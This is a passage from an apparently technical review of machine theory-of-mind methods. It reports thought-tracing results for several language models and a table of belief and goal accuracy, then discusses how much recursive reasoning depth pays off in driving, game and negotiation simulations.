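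The language model first divides a story into events and identifies which ones the person perceived. It then generates four hypotheses about the person's thoughts and revises them after each event. Whenever the person acts, the model rates how likely the action is under each hypothesis, on a six-point scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". Hypotheses with low ratings are dropped, and the model summarises the remaining ones at the end. These ratings replace the softmax policy, so the method doesn't need to solve a planning problem.

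Thought-tracing improved all four language models that Kim and colleagues tried it on. On a set of stories about people with true and false beliefs, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.5 to 76 per cent. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 73 per cent at its highest setting and produced considerably more text. Another test used conversations that people join and leave, so that some miss what others hear. Some questions were about what one participant thinks another believes. GPT-4o answered every question about a conversation correctly in 11 per cent of cases without thought-tracing and 42 per cent with it.

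The results were less encouraging for inferring goals. One test pairs a description of a person searching a house with questions about what the person believes or is looking for. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without thought-tracing.

| Language model | Beliefs, without | Beliefs, with | Goals, without | Goals, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 78.4 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
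| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0 | 59.8 | 42.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6 | 75.5 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.0 | 60.8 | 32.7 | 29.6 |

With thought-tracing, all four models got better at identifying beliefs and worse at identifying goals. Kim and colleagues noticed that when a person kept coming across an object without touching it, the models tended to mistake that object for the person's goal. Inverse planning would support the opposite conclusion, since someone who wanted the object would have picked it up. When the researchers also prompted the models to reason step by step before answering, three of the four identified goals better than they had without thought-tracing.

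Much of the benefit came from keeping track of who saw what, and less came from weighing the hypotheses. When Kim and colleagues left out the step that works out what the person perceived, GPT-4o lost between 7 and 17 percentage points, depending on the test. It lost between 0 and 4 when they instead gave all the hypotheses equal weight.

These language models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the scores do not show what language models can do now. The comparison of how much computation each method needs is likely to hold for longer. A language model can express a nested belief in one sentence, such as "Ann thinks Ben doesn't know she has left", without solving a problem for each layer. The computation needed for thought-tracing grows roughly with the length of the story and the number of hypotheses, rather than as M^l. But the observer no longer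 has any guarantee that the ratings match what a rational agent with those beliefs would do.

### Does deeper reasoning pay?

Hoang and Low tested a self-driving car that had to cross a junction while another car approached from the side. They ran it 800 times each at reasoning levels 0, 1 and 2, with a penalty of 1 for each step of delay and 100 for each accident. The car's average penalty was lower at levels 1 and 2 than at level 0. The other driver followed a script that treated the self-driving car's moves as random and usually chose the safest action. This is close to level-0 reasoning, so level 1 was already deep enough to model it.

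Simulations by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij suggest that the most useful depth of reasoning depends on the kind of game. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), agents of different levels played four competitive games. Agents at levels 1 and 2 clearly outperformed opponents who reasoned less deeply, but level 3 added comparatively little. *Negotiating with other minds* (2017) simulated bargaining between agents whose interests partly overlapped. Level 1 was of limited use there, but level 2 helped a great deal because agents could consider how to communicate their interests through their offers.

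Such signals first make sense at level 2. A level-1 agent thinks its partner is at level 0 and therefore infers nothing about anyone's mind, so the level-1 agent has no reason to try to influence what its partner infers. A level-2 agent thinks its partner may be trying to work out what it wants, so it can teach or bluff, as the level-2 buyer did in Alon and colleagues' maze. The benefits of further depth levelled off there too.

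Adding a level is worthwhile for an agent if the extra reward justifies the computation. In a nested MDP, an extra level takes little computation. Hoang and Low found that extra levels hardly affected the total planning time when the agent planned 10 steps ahead. In an interactive POMDP with 10 models per level, going from level 1 to level 2 adds 100 solutions, and going from level 2 to level 3 adds 1,000. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods* suggests using fewer particles for more deeply nested beliefs, because psychological research indicates that deeper beliefs are less likely to affect the best plan.

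An observer, by contrast, needs a model deep enough to describe the demonstrator, even if the demonstrator gains nothing by reasoning so deeply. Assuming too much depth can also cause errors, as when the level-3 seller misread honest buyers. The observer can start with a level-0 demonstrator and add a level only if this improves predictions of encounters not used to fit the model. Jha and colleagues hope to train a network to estimate the minimum level a situation requires, so that the observer wouldn't have to solve deeper models to find out that they're unnecessary.
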